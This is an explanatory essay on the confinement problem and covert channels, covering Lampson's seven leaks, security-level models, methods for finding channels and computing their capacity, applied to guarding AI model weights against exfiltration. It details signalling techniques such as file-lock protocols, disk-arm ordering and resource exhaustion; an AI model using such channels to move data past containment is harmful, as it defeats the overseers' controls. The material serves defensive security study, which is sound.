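# The confinement problem, covert channel bandwidth limits and the protection of AI model weights

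## The confinement problem and the kinds of leak

The confinement problem is how to run a program on secret data so that the program cannot pass the data to anyone but its caller. Butler Lampson named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Some of the leaks he described are obvious, such as a program copying the data into a file for somebody else to read. Others use parts of a computer that were not designed for communication, and he coined the term *covert channel* for these.

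Much of the early work on covert channels concerned military computers, which had to hold secrets of different grades together. The problem now also arises for a company that trains a large AI model. Training produces *model weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. The machines that store the weights also have to answer queries from outside, and they run a lot of software that the company did not write. If any of that software is hostile, the company is in much the same position as the customer in Lampson's article.

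### The customer and the service

In Lampson's set-up, a *customer* runs a *service*, which is someone else's program whose code the customer may have no right to inspect. For example, a firm might put its payroll through a tax program rented from another company. By 1973 designers already knew how to stop the service from reading files that the customer had not granted to it, but the service could still harm the customer in two ways. It might do its job badly, in which case the customer would at least have the wrong outputs as evidence for a claim. Or it might do the job perfectly but also send the input to the service's owner, generally without leaving any sign. Lampson saw no general technical cure for bad work short of certifying the program, but he had some hope of one for leaks.

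Lampson wanted to confine arbitrary programs, so that no program could leak data once confined. He did not require every program to keep working under confinement, and a program that tried to escape might well be trapped.

Lampson numbered his seven leaks from 0 to 6, roughly from obvious to subtle. Leak 0 needs only memory. The service stores the customer's input and hands it over when its owner calls it. In leak 1, the service writes the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory, which the owner can read at any time. In leak 2, the service writes the data to a temporary file and gives its owner access. The owner checks periodically for the file and reads it before the service finishes and the file disappears. A system cannot reasonably forbid temporary files, because ordinary computing needs them. In leak 3, the service sends a message to one of the owner's processes (running programs)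 through the system's own messaging facility.

Leak 4 is through the bill, which the owner is entitled to receive. The natural unit for such a leak is the bit, a choice between 0 and 1. A service free to charge any sum up to $10,000, to the cent, can choose among about a million bills, so its choice can carry just under 20 bits. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. In a variant, the owner pays for the computing resources the service consumes, so the service can encode data in the amount of time it uses. The remedy is to make the customer pay instead.

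The last two leaks, which made the problem hard, came from A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. Leak 5 uses file locks, and leak 6 uses the load that a program puts on the machine.

### One bit through a file lock

Many systems have an *interlock* on files, which stops one program from opening a file for writing while another has it open for reading, so that readers don't pick up half-finished changes. The leak requires only that the service is allowed to read some files that the service's owner is allowed to write to, and neither has to put anything into them.

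An open file stands for true and a closed file for false. A program sets a file to true by opening it, retrying if the other program has it open at that moment, and sets it to false by closing it. To read the value, the other program tries to open the file. The value is true if the attempt fails and false if it succeeds, in which case the program immediately closes the file again. With three such files, which Lampson called *data*, *sendclock* and *receiveclock*, the service can send its owner a stream of bits. The table shows how a single 1 passes from the service (the sender) to the owner's program (the receiver).

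| Step | Action | *data* | *sendclock* | *receiveclock* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nobody holds any of the files | closed | closed | closed |
| 1 | Sender opens *data* to signify a 1, then opens *sendclock* | open | open | closed |
| 2 | Receiver finds *sendclock* open, tests *data*, records a 1, and opens *receiveclock* | open | open | open |
| 3 | Sender finds *receiveclock* open and closes *sendclock* | open | closed | open |
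| 4 | Receiver finds *sendclock* closed and closes *receiveclock* | open | closed | closed |
| 5 | Sender finds *receiveclock* closed and sets *data* for the next bit | next bit | closed | closed |

To send a 0, the sender leaves *data* closed in step 1, and the other steps stay the same. An open *sendclock* means that a bit is ready, and an open *receiveclock* means that the bit has arrived. Each program waits for the other before taking its next step, so neither needs a clock, and the method works however unevenly the operating system divides the processor between them. A busy machine slows the transmission but doesn't corrupt it. The service does nothing except open and close files that it has permission to read.

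This leak is easy to close, but only if a designer notices it. If someone tries to write a file that a confined program is reading, the system can make a copy for the confined program and let the write proceed, so that the writer gets no hint that anyone was reading.

Leak 6 sends information through the machine's speed rather than through a lock or a file. The service varies how much it computes, or how often it makes the system fetch blocks of memory (*pages*) from disk, and a program running at the same time observes the machine speeding up and slowing down. A University of North Carolina course page gives the simplest code, in which the service computes for a fixed interval to send a 1 and sleeps for the same interval to send a 0. Other users' work adds noise, but Lampson argued that information theory supplies encodings that get a message through reliably however small the service's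 effect on the machine, as long as it is not zero, though the data rate might be very low.

Bandwidth was not always so low in practice. Van Vleck recalls on the website Multicians that in about 1976, while explaining the security of Multics, a time-sharing operating system, he dismissed timing channels as too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later Bob Mullen showed him two processes in the terminal room. Whatever was typed into the first came out of the second a few seconds later, at the speed of a teletype. The sending process read or did not read certain pages of a public library file. The receiving process then read the same pages and timed itself, since a page already in memory comes back faster than one on disk. This ran on a large MIT installation under average load, and the only sign of noise was an occasional X in place of a letter where the crude code had lost its place. The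 two men never computed the channel's bandwidth, but their demonstration showed that noise alone does not make such a channel useless.

### Lampson's rules

Lampson first addressed leak 0 by requiring a confined program to be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Most systems of the day could easily enforce this. He then gave a rule, *total isolation*, that is sufficient to confine a memoryless program: a confined program shall make no calls on any other program.

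He immediately rejected it as impractical. "Any other program" includes the supervisor, the core of the operating system, and a program that cannot call the supervisor cannot open a file. Exempting calls that look harmless would not work, because the file-lock leak uses only such calls. The system-load leak is harder to prevent, because input and output, paging and processor scheduling all involve the supervisor whether or not the program calls it. Forty years later, in the survey *The Confinement Problem*, Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013) took the rule to its logical conclusion, a totally isolated process that would produce no output and need no processor, storage or network.

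Lampson's next rule, *transitivity*, lets a confined program call an untrusted one, but the system must confine that program too. This works because the system can impose confinement on any program while it runs. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it not to leak the data or help a confined program leak them.

Confinement now depends entirely on the supervisor, which deserves trust only if it blocks every channel. Somebody must first list those channels, and Lampson admitted that there is "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. Later work has had to accept this limitation. Lampson offered his own examples as the full range he had been able to think of, and asked the reader to accept them as a sufficient list for the sake of a plausibility argument. His case that confinement is achievable therefore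 holds only to the extent that the list is complete.

Lampson sorted the channels into three classes. *Storage* channels use anything the supervisor stores that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. *Legitimate* channels are outputs the service is meant to have, such as the bill. *Covert* channels, as he used the term, are those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the service's effect on system load. He classed the file-lock leak as a storage channel, and thought fairly straightforward techniques would deal with storage channels once the designer had identified all the kinds of storage.

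For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed *masking*, which requires the confined program to let its caller determine everything it feeds into them. Crowell and colleagues paraphrase this as the caller being able to "distinguish" the inputs, which is too weak because the caller must fix what they are. Masking a bill means letting customers write their own, and Lampson pointed out that industrial purchasing works this way. The vendor publishes a price specification, the customer computes the sum and sends a purchase order, and the vendor may refuse it. If the sum follows from the specification, the service has no freedom to hide a message in it.

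A covert channel needs one more rule, because a program cannot be trusted to load the machine by a set amount. *Enforcement* requires the supervisor to make the program's effect on the channel match what the caller specified, by slowing the program down, generating spurious disk references, "or whatever". If the caller specifies a hundred disk reads a second, the supervisor delays any excess reads and generates extra ones to make up any shortfall, so an observer counts a hundred regardless of the data. Lampson called this conceptually straightforward but conceded that it might be expensive. It works only if the caller's figures do not depend on the secret, a condition the note leaves implicit.

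Lampson mentioned a less demanding option for customers willing to accept some leakage, in a single sentence near the end of his paper: bound the capacity of the covert channels. *Capacity* is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a channel can carry data reliably. Security engineers more often call it *bandwidth*, a word that strictly belongs to analogue signals and is measured in hertz. Lampson did not say how much leakage a customer should accept, but the US Department of Defense suggested figures in the 1980s.

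### Security levels and Lipner's reply

Steven Lipner responded with *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* at a symposium on operating systems in November 1975. He observed that confinement has much the same aim as a kind of access control then being developed for military systems.

On most computers the owner of a file decides who may read it. This *discretionary* policy cannot stop a *Trojan horse*, a program that does a useful job but also secretly serves someone else. Loepere (1984), in *Covert Channel Analysis*, an internal bulletin of the Multics project, explains how one would work on a machine with classified files. People with comparatively low clearances write most programs. When a user with a high clearance runs one of these programs, it also reads whatever that user may read and passes it to the author. Under a discretionary policy the program needs no subtle channels, because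 it runs with the user's rights and can give the author the files directly.

Under a *mandatory policy*, users do not have that choice. The system sets the access rules, usually through security levels such as secret and unclassified, and neither users nor their programs can change them. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known model at MITRE in 1973. In their model, a process may read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it. The rule about writing is called the *\*-property*, or star property. A Trojan horse running at the secret level can still read secret files, but the system will block it from copying them into an unclassified file where its author could pick them up.

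A system's *trusted computing base* (TCB) is the hardware and software that must work correctly for such a policy to hold. Lampson's trusted supervisor is an early version of the idea. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a handbook from the US National Computer Security Center, Gligor (1993) stresses that most applications running on a TCB are untrusted, and that running them without undue loss of security is one of the main reasons for having a TCB. Bringing every program that might conceal a Trojan horse inside the trusted part would be impractical. Van Vleck argued for something closer to this on the Multicians site. He suggested that a system could refuse to run a program at the secret level until someone had examined it and certified it free of Trojan horses, which he expected to be easier than examining an operating system's kernel. This would replace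 confinement, and it would depend on the examiner finding any Trojan horse in the program.

According to Purdue University's lecture notes *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Lipner argued that the \*-property solves the confinement problem for storage channels. The designer has to identify every object in the system that can hold data, which is difficult but possible. Lipner thought an older rule, the high-water mark, would also work. It gives any new object the classification of the most highly classified thing its creator has read.

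A month before the symposium, Saltzer (1975) identified a flaw in the high-water mark in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, an informal working paper at MIT's Project MAC. If programs at lower levels can tell that an object exists even when they cannot read it, a confined program can encode a ten-bit message as a number below 2<sup>10</sup> (1,024) and create that many objects. Any less classified job can then count them, even though every object is labelled correctly. Saltzer read the \*-property as also preventing detectable creation, and he was impressed enough to suggest renaming it the "confinement property".

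That was too hopeful, judging by an episode from a MITRE project that Millen recalls in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*. He had just proved mathematically that an experimental security kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model. In a meeting, the kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, then explained how a high-level process could signal to a lower-level one by using up the disk quota, which the lower-level process could detect. The proof was sound, but it covered only the things that the model treated as objects, and the remaining disk space was not one of them. Lipner's approach therefore depends mostly on his condition that the designer identify all the objects, which is very nearly the same as Lampson's problem of listing the channels.

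Lipner was much less confident about closing timing channels. Every process can tell how long its operations take, and on a shared machine those times depend on what other processes are doing. To close the channels, the system would have to show each process a *virtual time* that depended only on that process's own activity, so that a given function always appeared to take the same time, however busy the machine was. Lipner doubted that this was possible, since users can look at a clock outside the system. He concluded that closing the covert channel "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in the lecture slides *Confinement*, Hook 2007), and thought it might well be impossible on a system with shared physical resources.

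Van Vleck's account helps explain the penalty. To hide how much processor time a secret process uses, the scheduler would have to reserve slots for the higher levels in advance and leave the processor idle whenever those levels had no work. Hiding the page faults that Mullen exploited would take extra bookkeeping and disk reads. A time-sharing system is meant to give one user what another is not using, and the receiver observes that transfer, so it is hard to see how a designer could close the channel without making the system less efficient.

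### How the meaning of "covert channel" widened

Lampson's three classes have since changed. According to Millen, people now count both storage channels and timing channels as covert, and treat Lampson's legitimate channels as cases of *information hiding*. Hiding a message inside data that look ordinary is usually called *steganography*, and Millen's stock example is a picture in which the two lowest-order bits of every pixel carry the secret. Parties who use a covert channel are not supposed to communicate at all, whereas parties who use information hiding may communicate, but within restrictions on what they may say.

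The standard definition of a covert channel for US government systems came from the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* of 1983, known as the Orange Book. It describes a communication channel that lets a process transfer information "in a manner that violates the system's security policy". The National Academies' *Appendix F Glossary* adds that the processes cooperate and do not violate the access control, so the policy fails even though every operation is permitted.

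Gligor notes that whether something is a covert channel depends on the policy. A mechanism that lets one user signal another is a covert channel if the policy requires complete separation between them, but an authorised channel if the policy uses security levels that allow the first user to send messages to the second. Covert channels also matter for integrity, because they can let bad data in. In Gligor's example, a Trojan horse in an accounts-payable program takes covert instructions from an unauthorised user and prints cheques.

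Within the wider meaning, a *storage channel* is one in which the sender changes some stored state and the receiver reads it, directly or indirectly. In a *timing channel*, the sender changes how long something takes and the receiver measures the time. The file locks and the disk quota are storage channels, and Mullen's page faults are a timing channel. The line between them is not clean, and Millen jokes that people can't work out the difference. For example, the position of a disk drive's arm is a stored state, but a program detects where another program left the arm by how soon, or in what order, its own requests come back. The distinction is still useful because a timing channel requires both sides to share some notion of time, which a designer can try to remove.

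It is also uncertain whether anyone exploits covert channels in practice. The attacker has to plant a Trojan horse that finds the sensitive data, encodes them and leaks them over a long period to a receiver running at the same time, all without setting off the system's alarms. Millen reports that when asked at a workshop whether covert channels are really used, Bob Morris answered only "Yes". This is thin evidence because it describes no specific case, although secrecy may well explain the lack of detail.

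### Side channels, sizes and enclaves

A covert channel has a sender who is trying to communicate, whereas in a *side channel* the sender is a victim, an honest program that leaks information to an attacker through its normal operation. *Time Protection (2018)*, a paper on operating-system design, gives the example of a victim whose virtual machine shares hardware with a hostile one on a public cloud. The physical mechanism is often the same in both cases, but a colluding sender can choose the encoding that carries the most data, so a covert channel represents the worst case for how fast a mechanism can leak. Both are risks for AI weights, since hostile software on the server could transmit the weights deliberately, and an honest server could still reveal something about them to an observer.

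How much a given leak rate matters depends on the size of the secret. Engineers measure channel speed in bits per second and file size in bytes, which are eight bits each. Millen remarks that a person's most valuable information is probably a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in under nine minutes at one bit per second. The weights of the largest AI models run to terabytes, and a single terabyte, or eight trillion bits, would take about 250,000 years to leak at the same rate. A channel of one bit per second is therefore disastrous for anyone guarding a key but close to harmless for anyone guarding only the weights.

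*Exfiltration* is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a protected system. The protected place is usually called an *enclave*, a term with two senses. A *hardware enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a processor feature that shields one program and its memory from the rest of the machine. A *weight enclave* is a physically isolated segment of a network that holds the model weights and the machines that must read them. A hardware enclave protects the program inside from a hostile operating system or machine owner, but does not by itself prevent that program from sending data out. A weight enclave is closer to Lampson's problem because it is meant to keep the data in even if something inside has turned hostile. It can also have a *rate cap*, a fixed limit, ideally enforced in hardware, on how much data can leave in a given time. The cap applies Lampson's alternative of bounding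 channel capacity to the whole boundary at once, so it does not require a complete list of the channels that pass through the capped connection. It does not limit data that leaves by any other path.

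## How covert channels are found

Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could list every channel in a system. Researchers who tried anyway began by defining a channel in a standard form. Gligor describes it as a variable inside the TCB, an operation that lets the sender alter the variable, and an operation that lets the receiver view it. Most of these operations are *system calls*, which a program uses to ask the operating system to do things such as open a file or start another program. The analyst looks for every such combination that can carry information in violation of the policy. In a system with security levels, the forbidden flow is usually from a *high* process, which may read secrets, to a *low* one, which may not.

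### Recurring types

Many covert channels depend on a shared resource that can run out. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696* describes the classic case. A high process sends a 1 by using up the last free record on a shared disk pack, or a 0 by leaving it free, and a low process reads the bit by testing whether the pack is full. This *resource-exhaustion* channel works equally well with any fixed-length table that the operating system keeps for all its users, such as the list of open files.

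In an *event-count* channel, the sender changes a shared count without exhausting a resource. Suppose the system numbers processes in the order they start. The low process starts a process and notes its number. The high process then starts one of its own to send a 1, or does nothing to send a 0. When the low process starts another, a gap in the numbers means a 1. Other users' processes also cause gaps, so the channel is noisy. The number of free disk blocks can serve the same purpose, and a UNIX program can request it from the system.

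Error messages can also carry data. An *upgraded directory* has a higher security level than the directory that contains it. A low process may remove an upgraded directory, but UNIX refuses if there are still files in it. A high process can therefore signal a bit by putting a file into the directory or taking it out, and the low process reads the bit by trying to remove the directory. No other user can disturb the signal, because the two processes can keep the directory to themselves. Multics did not have this channel because it allowed users to remove a directory together with its contents. Changing UNIX to match would break programs that rely on the refusal.

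Processor scheduling creates timing channels. The system lets each process run for a *quantum*, typically between 50 and 1,000 milliseconds, before switching to the next. The sender can vary how much of each quantum it uses, while the receiver measures how long it waits for its own turn. Alternatively, the two can agree on a series of times at which the sender will run to send a 1 or sleep to send a 0. The receiver can tell which, because two processes cannot run on one processor at once. Bishop (1999), in *Communication Between Virtual Machines Using the CPU*, traces a scheduling channel to an October 1977 paper by Marv Schaefer and colleagues, who studied KVM/370, a hardened version of an IBM operating system that gave each user a *virtual machine*, or simulated computer. The only remedy Bishop lists is not to share any resources among the virtual machines.

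Gligor calls such channels *fundamental* because they appear wherever processes share hardware, regardless of how the designers interpret the security policy. The directory channel is *specific* to one design, and the designers could remove it but would lose some compatibility. Gligor calls a channel *unjustifiable* if nobody can show a good reason for keeping it.

The sender and receiver usually have to coordinate as well, as they did through the two clock files in Lampson's file-lock leak. Gligor points out that the receiver can easily acknowledge each bit in a system with security levels, because the policy allows a low process to send messages to a high one. The two processes then need to hide only the traffic from high to low.

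### The disk arm

Millen credits Schaefer with another channel from this period, which uses the arm of a disk drive. A disk stores data on concentric tracks, and the arm carries the head that reads them from one track to another. To save movement, many drives do not serve requests in order of arrival. The arm sweeps from the rim to the centre and back again, and the drive serves each request as the head reaches the right track. Engineers call this the *elevator algorithm*, since a lift collects its passengers in much the same way. Karger, Mason and colleagues, in *System and method for reducing storage channels in disk systems*, a patent from the computer maker Digital Equipment, explain how a Trojan horse could exploit it:

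1. The low process asks for track 55 and waits until the head arrives there.
2. The Trojan horse, running in the high process, asks for track 53 to send a 0 or track 57 to send a 1, and at once gives up the processor.
3. The low process asks for both track 52 and track 58.
4. The arm continues in the direction it has already taken before it turns round. If the request for track 52 finishes first, the bit is 0. If the request for track 58 finishes first, the bit is 1.

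The low process needs no clock, only the order in which its two requests finish. Karger and colleagues therefore treat this as a storage channel, in which the stored state is the direction of the disk arm. However, the low process cannot read that direction. It infers the direction from which request finishes first, so each request in effect acts as a clock for the other. The low process could also have requested track 52 alone and timed the reply, which would have made this an ordinary timing channel. Millen recalls that Wray described the disk arm as a timing channel with a storage exploitation, but wonders whether it was the other way round.

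In 1983, Richard Kemmerer proposed sorting channels by what the sender uses. As Crowell and colleagues explain his scheme, an overt channel uses data objects such as files and buffers, while a covert channel uses things that are not data objects, such as locks and busy flags. Covert channels include both storage and timing channels under this scheme. Wray (1992) argued that some channels have aspects of both storage and timing channels and fit neither category. Crowell and colleagues present this as a challenge to Kemmerer, but Wray was criticizing the traditional division between storage and timing channels, and he relied on Kemmerer's search method to complement his own.

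Gligor agrees with Wray in theory and keeps the terms "storage channel" and "timing channel" only for consistency with the Orange Book. Every timing channel uses at least one stored variable, if only for an instant. A timing channel becomes a storage channel if the two processes coordinate through shared variables instead of a clock, and a storage channel becomes a timing channel if they use a clock instead of shared variables. The disk arm is an example. The distinction still mattered to developers because the Orange Book required a search for storage channels at a lower grade of system than a search for timing channels.

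### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

Kemmerer thought most earlier ways of looking for channels were ad hoc, and he offered a procedure, the *shared resource matrix*, that a second analyst could repeat. It works on *attributes* of shared resources, such as a file's length or lock state, rather than on whole resources.

1. List the operations that users' programs can call, and the attributes that these operations read or modify.
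2. Draw a table with a row for each operation and a column for each attribute. Write R where the operation reads the attribute and M where it modifies it.
3. Add the indirect reads. If one operation reads attribute *x*, and another sets *x* according to the value of attribute *y*, then the operation that reads *x* also reads *y* indirectly, so write an R for it under *y*. Repeat until there is nothing left to add. Mathematicians call this a *transitive closure*.
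4. For each column that contains both an R and an M, ask whether a high process could do the modifying and a low process the reading.
5. For each channel that survives, look for a way to use it in practice.

The example is a toy system with four operations. *Append* adds a block to a file, or fails if the disk is full. *Read* returns the contents of a file. *Check* sets a warning flag if the disk is nearly full and clears the flag otherwise. *Status* returns the flag. Users at every level share one disk and one flag. The table shows the matrix after step 3, with the indirect reads in brackets.

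| Operation | File contents | Free space | Warning flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *append* | M | R, M | |
| *read* | R | (R) | |
| *check* | | R | M |
| *status* | | (R) | R |

*Status* returns a flag that *check* sets from the amount of free space, though *status* itself does not consult the disk. *Read* has its bracketed entry because an *append* that fails for lack of space leaves the file unchanged.

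In step 4, Kemmerer's analyst gives each candidate one of four labels: L if the two processes may legally communicate anyway, N if the receiver learns nothing useful, S if the sender and receiver are the same process, and P if the candidate is a potential covert channel. File contents get an L here because the access rules already determine who may write to a file and who may read it. Free space gets a P because a high process can fill the disk and a low one can run *check* and *status* to find out whether it is full.

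The warning flag also gets a P, because the high process can use it to signal the low process. The low process can nearly fill the disk while the flag is still clear. The high process then runs *check* to send a 1, or does nothing to send a 0, and the low process reads the flag. An analyst without the table could easily overlook this channel, because *check* takes no data from its caller.

The method needs no security levels for internal variables, which avoids one large source of false alarms, but an analyst cannot prove a single operation safe on its own. Adding a fifth operation to the toy system would mean rechecking the whole table, since the new operation might read something that one of the other four modifies. The closure can also introduce false alarms, because the marks show that an operation reads *y* and modifies *x* but not whether the new value of *x* depends on *y*. An analyst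 working from the marks alone has to assume that it does. In principle the matrix covers both storage and timing channels, though Gligor notes that it gives no specific help in finding timing channels.

Analysts can apply the matrix to almost any description of a system, including plain English. Millen says people preferred it to other methods partly because they could use it with only a summary of the system's commands, though he does not recommend this. Gligor's handbook shows why by comparing two matrices for three file-system variables in Secure Xenix, a high-security version of a UNIX system. One was based on the reference manuals and the other on an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals missed about half the operations that used one of the variables and a third of those that used another. Even for the operations that the manuals did connect with these variables, the code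 analysis added marks to more than half of the entries.

### Information-flow analysis

In *information-flow analysis*, the analyst works through a program, or a formal specification of it, one statement at a time. The approach goes back to work by Dorothy Denning and by Millen in 1976. Some flows are explicit. The statement `a := b` copies the value of *b* into *a*, so information flows from *b* to *a*. Others are implicit:

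`if v = k then w := b else w := c`

Anyone who sees *w* afterwards may be able to tell whether *v* was equal to *k*, so information flows from *v* to *w* here as well, even though nothing copies *v* into *w*.

The analyst then adds a rule that if information flows from *x* to *y*, the security level of *y* must be at least as high as that of *x*. A tool can apply this rule to every statement and generate formulas such as *level(a) ≥ level(b)*. It combines the formulas along each path through the program and passes them to a theorem prover. Any formula the prover cannot prove may indicate a covert channel.

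This kind of flow analysis finds every flow that leads to a covert channel in the text the analyst gives it, but it also produces many false alarms. When analysts ran a flow tool on the specification of SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, they could not prove 68 of the resulting formulas, and only 14 of those involved covert channels. In another case, a tool reported 117 illegal flows in a 20-line program, and all but one were false.

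The false alarms arise because the method needs a security level for every variable. Covert channels typically use internal variables that have no fixed level, such as a count or a table entry whose level depends on who is using it. Gligor gives an example from the Secure Xenix call *msgget*, which finds or creates a message queue. Information can flow from one caller's request into an internal variable, and from there into the result a later caller receives. The levels depend on the callers, so the formula cannot be proved. But the code checks each caller's right to write and to read before either half of the flow can happen, and these checks block every illegal flow.

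To rule out such cases, an analyst has to consider the code's meaning as well as its form. Researchers did this by hand for Secure Xenix, which took two programmer-years. Gligor and a colleague later built a tool that accounted for the access checks, so it did not report flows like the one in *msgget*. The part that handles the checks may need rewriting for each new system, because systems implement security policies differently. According to Millen, the earlier tools were little used because they worked on formal specifications and "no real programmer liked to write formal specifications".

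### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer took a different approach in 1982 by defining what it would mean for no information to pass at all. They treated the TCB as an abstract machine that receives inputs from user processes. Each input produces an output for the process that gave it and may change the machine's internal state.

Let *X* and *Y* be two processes, and let *w* be any sequence of inputs that starts from the machine's initial state and ends with an input from *Y*. Write *Y(w)* for the output that *Y* receives from that last input, and *w/X* for the same sequence with all of *X*'s inputs deleted. Then *X* is *noninterfering* with *Y* if, for every such *w*,

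*Y(w) = Y(w/X)*

In words, *Y* always gets the same answers as it would if *X* had never done anything. In the toy system, suppose one more block will bring the disk to the warning level. Let *w* be an *append* by *X*, then a *check* by *Y*, then a *status* by *Y*. The final output is a warning. If *X*'s input is deleted, *Y* runs *check* and *status* on a disk that still has enough space, and gets no warning. The outputs differ, so *X* interferes with *Y*.

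One counterexample shows interference, but a proof of noninterference has to cover input sequences of any length, because the machine might store something that *X* did and reveal it to *Y* much later. In 1984 Goguen and Meseguer made such proofs more practical with their *unwinding theorem*, which lets a proof check single inputs instead of whole sequences. Two states are *Y-equivalent* if *Y* cannot tell them apart, now or after any further inputs. The theorem states that *X* is noninterfering with *Y* if and only if every input from *X*, in every state, leaves the machine in a state that is *Y*-equivalent to the one before.

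To apply the theorem, an analyst usually gives each internal variable a security level and treats two states as equivalent if they match in all the variables that *Y* may see. The analyst must then prove that *Y*'s outputs depend only on those variables, that inputs from a higher-level *X* do not change them, and that no input from anyone lets a hidden variable affect a visible one.

The toy system fails whichever levels the analyst chooses. If free space is visible to *Y*, *X* changes a visible variable by appending to a file. If free space is hidden but the flag is visible, *check* lets a hidden variable affect a visible one. If both are hidden, *status* gives *Y* an output that depends on a hidden variable. The choice of levels changes which part of the proof fails, but the proof should always fail because the channel is real.

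Gligor lists avoiding false alarms as an advantage of noninterference. But Millen, who contributed to that part of the handbook, says in his retrospective that an analyst who does not find the best way to define what *Y* can view ends up with the same false flows as before. Both can be right, since the definition of noninterference counts only genuine influence, but a proof that uses badly chosen levels can fail even where there is no influence.

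A noninterference proof also requires a formal description of the system and covers only the outputs in that description, which are normally things like data values and error messages. It covers timing channels only if the description includes how long each answer takes. The noninterference condition does not distinguish between a channel that carries one bit a year and one that carries a million bits a second.

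Gligor considered the method impractical to apply by hand to a trusted computing base of significant size, and in 1993 no tools could handle one either. He thought it worked best for showing that trusted processes are isolated from one another, and less well for a kernel with many shared variables. Analysts still used it to find covert channels in LOCK, an experimental secure kernel.

### Potential and real channels

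Searching a specification or source code turns up *potential* channels. A potential channel is *real* only if some sequence of calls can send data through it on a running system. For example, the UNIX calls *read* and *write* share an internal function, and some of the information flows in that function occur only during a write. An analysis of the function lists those flows as potential channels for both calls, but *read* can never trigger them.

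Gligor gives two tables of potential and real channels in Secure Xenix. The rows are system calls and the columns are shared variables. A capital A means the call can send data by altering the variable, and a capital V means it can receive data by viewing the variable. A lowercase *a* or *v* marks an alteration or view that is no use for communication.

One of the columns is the file table, the system's list of open files. The call *creat* makes a file and opens it, which takes up an entry in the table. A high process can use *creat* to fill the table, and a low process can call *open* to find out whether any entries are left, so *creat* gets a capital A. The call *fork*, which starts a copy of the running process, also alters the file table, because the system has to record that another process is using the same open files. But *fork* only increases a count within the existing entries, so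 it cannot fill the table and gets a small *a*.

Gligor points out that an analyst could avoid this distinction by treating the count as a separate variable, in which case *fork* would not appear to alter the file table. The final list of real channels should be the same either way, but the list of potential channels depends on how finely the analyst divides the system's state.

A call's usefulness to a spy can also depend on the circumstances. If a file does not exist, *creat* uses one of the system's *inodes*, the records that UNIX keeps for each file, so a spy can signal through the number of free inodes. If the file already exists, *creat* empties it, which frees disk blocks but doesn't change the number of free inodes. An analyst who tests only one case will miss the other channel.

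People have to do this sorting by hand. Gligor did not regard it as a heavy burden, because there are typically several orders of magnitude fewer potential channels than flows through the TCB's interface. An analyst can prove that a channel is real by demonstrating it, but failing to think of a demonstration does not prove that an attacker couldn't.

### How complete a search can be

Wray argued that his method for timing channels, together with Kemmerer's matrix, could construct every channel in a computer system. According to Crowell and colleagues, Kemmerer sought only better assurance, not a guarantee, that an analyst had found all the channels.

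Wray's claim can hold only for the parts of the system that the analyst includes. Millen's proof about the MITRE kernel had a similar limit, which is why it missed the disk-quota leak. Kemmerer's matrix can catch such a leak, since any shared attribute can have a column, but the analyst has to know that the quota exists and that a program can detect when it has run out. To catch Mullen's page-fault channel, the matrix would need a column for which pages are in memory, and an analyst working from a list of commands is unlikely to think of adding one.

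Analysis of a formal specification can also miss channels in code that the specification leaves out. Researchers compared SCOMP's specification with its code, in a study that Gligor calls thorough but informal, and found that a significant amount of the code had no counterpart in the specification. This code included routines for performance monitoring, auditing and debugging, which the designers considered irrelevant to the security policy. The routines' variables could still serve as storage channels, and the flow tool that examined the specification could not have found them, even if it missed nothing in the specification.

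Gligor therefore recommended searching the source code as well, which could reveal every storage channel except those that the hardware causes. The search also shows where to insert delays or monitoring, but it takes a lot of skilled labour. A specification is available earlier, while the design is still easy to change. By the time the manuals are ready, it may be too late to remove a channel, because other programs may already depend on the behaviour that causes it.

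The largest gap was in hardware. Gligor wrote that a complete analysis should cover the processor's instructions and the registers visible to programs, but as of 1993 there had been little practical work on this. An analysis of software alone can miss channels such as the one through the disk arm. In the system that Karger and colleagues describe, the disk controller decides the order in which to serve requests. An analyst who read all of the operating system's code would see the requests and replies, but not the rule that lets one process influence the order of another's replies. Modern processors contain many more such rules, and their manufacturers do not publish all of them.

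## How the capacity of a channel is calculated

Whether a covert channel matters depends largely on how fast it can leak information. US evaluators compared each channel with limits set in bits per second, so vendors needed a calculation that others could repeat. They took it from the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948.

### Counting the possible transmissions

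A sender who can choose among *N* distinct messages conveys log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, which is how a choice among a million bills carries about 20 bits. Let *N(t)* be the number of distinct transmissions that take exactly time *t*. The capacity of a channel without noise is

*C* = lim (log<sub>2</sub> *N(t)*) / *t*, as *t* goes to infinity

Moskowitz and Miller (1994), in *Simple Timing Channels*, give an example that is small enough to work by hand. A chess program on a shared computer replies in 1 millisecond (ms) when it has one user and in 2 ms when it has more. A low process plays chess, and a high process signals to it by joining in or staying away. If nobody else plays, every transmission is a string of short and long replies. Only one transmission lasts 1 ms. Two last 2 ms (two short replies or one long one), three last 3 ms, and five last 4 ms. A transmission of *t* ms starts either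 with a short reply, which leaves *t* − 1 ms, or with a long one, which leaves *t* − 2 ms. Therefore

*N(t)* = *N(t − 1)* + *N(t − 2)*

Over long periods, *N(t)* grows like *x<sup>t</sup>* for some number *x*. Substituting this and dividing by *x<sup>t</sup>* gives 1 = *x*<sup>−1</sup> + *x*<sup>−2</sup>, whose positive root is about 1.618. The capacity is log<sub>2</sub> 1.618, or 0.694 bits per millisecond, which is 694 bits per second. The ratio log<sub>2</sub> *N(t)*/*t* approaches this limit fairly quickly. It is 0.648 bits per millisecond at 10 ms, when there are 89 possible transmissions, and 0.690 at 100 ms.

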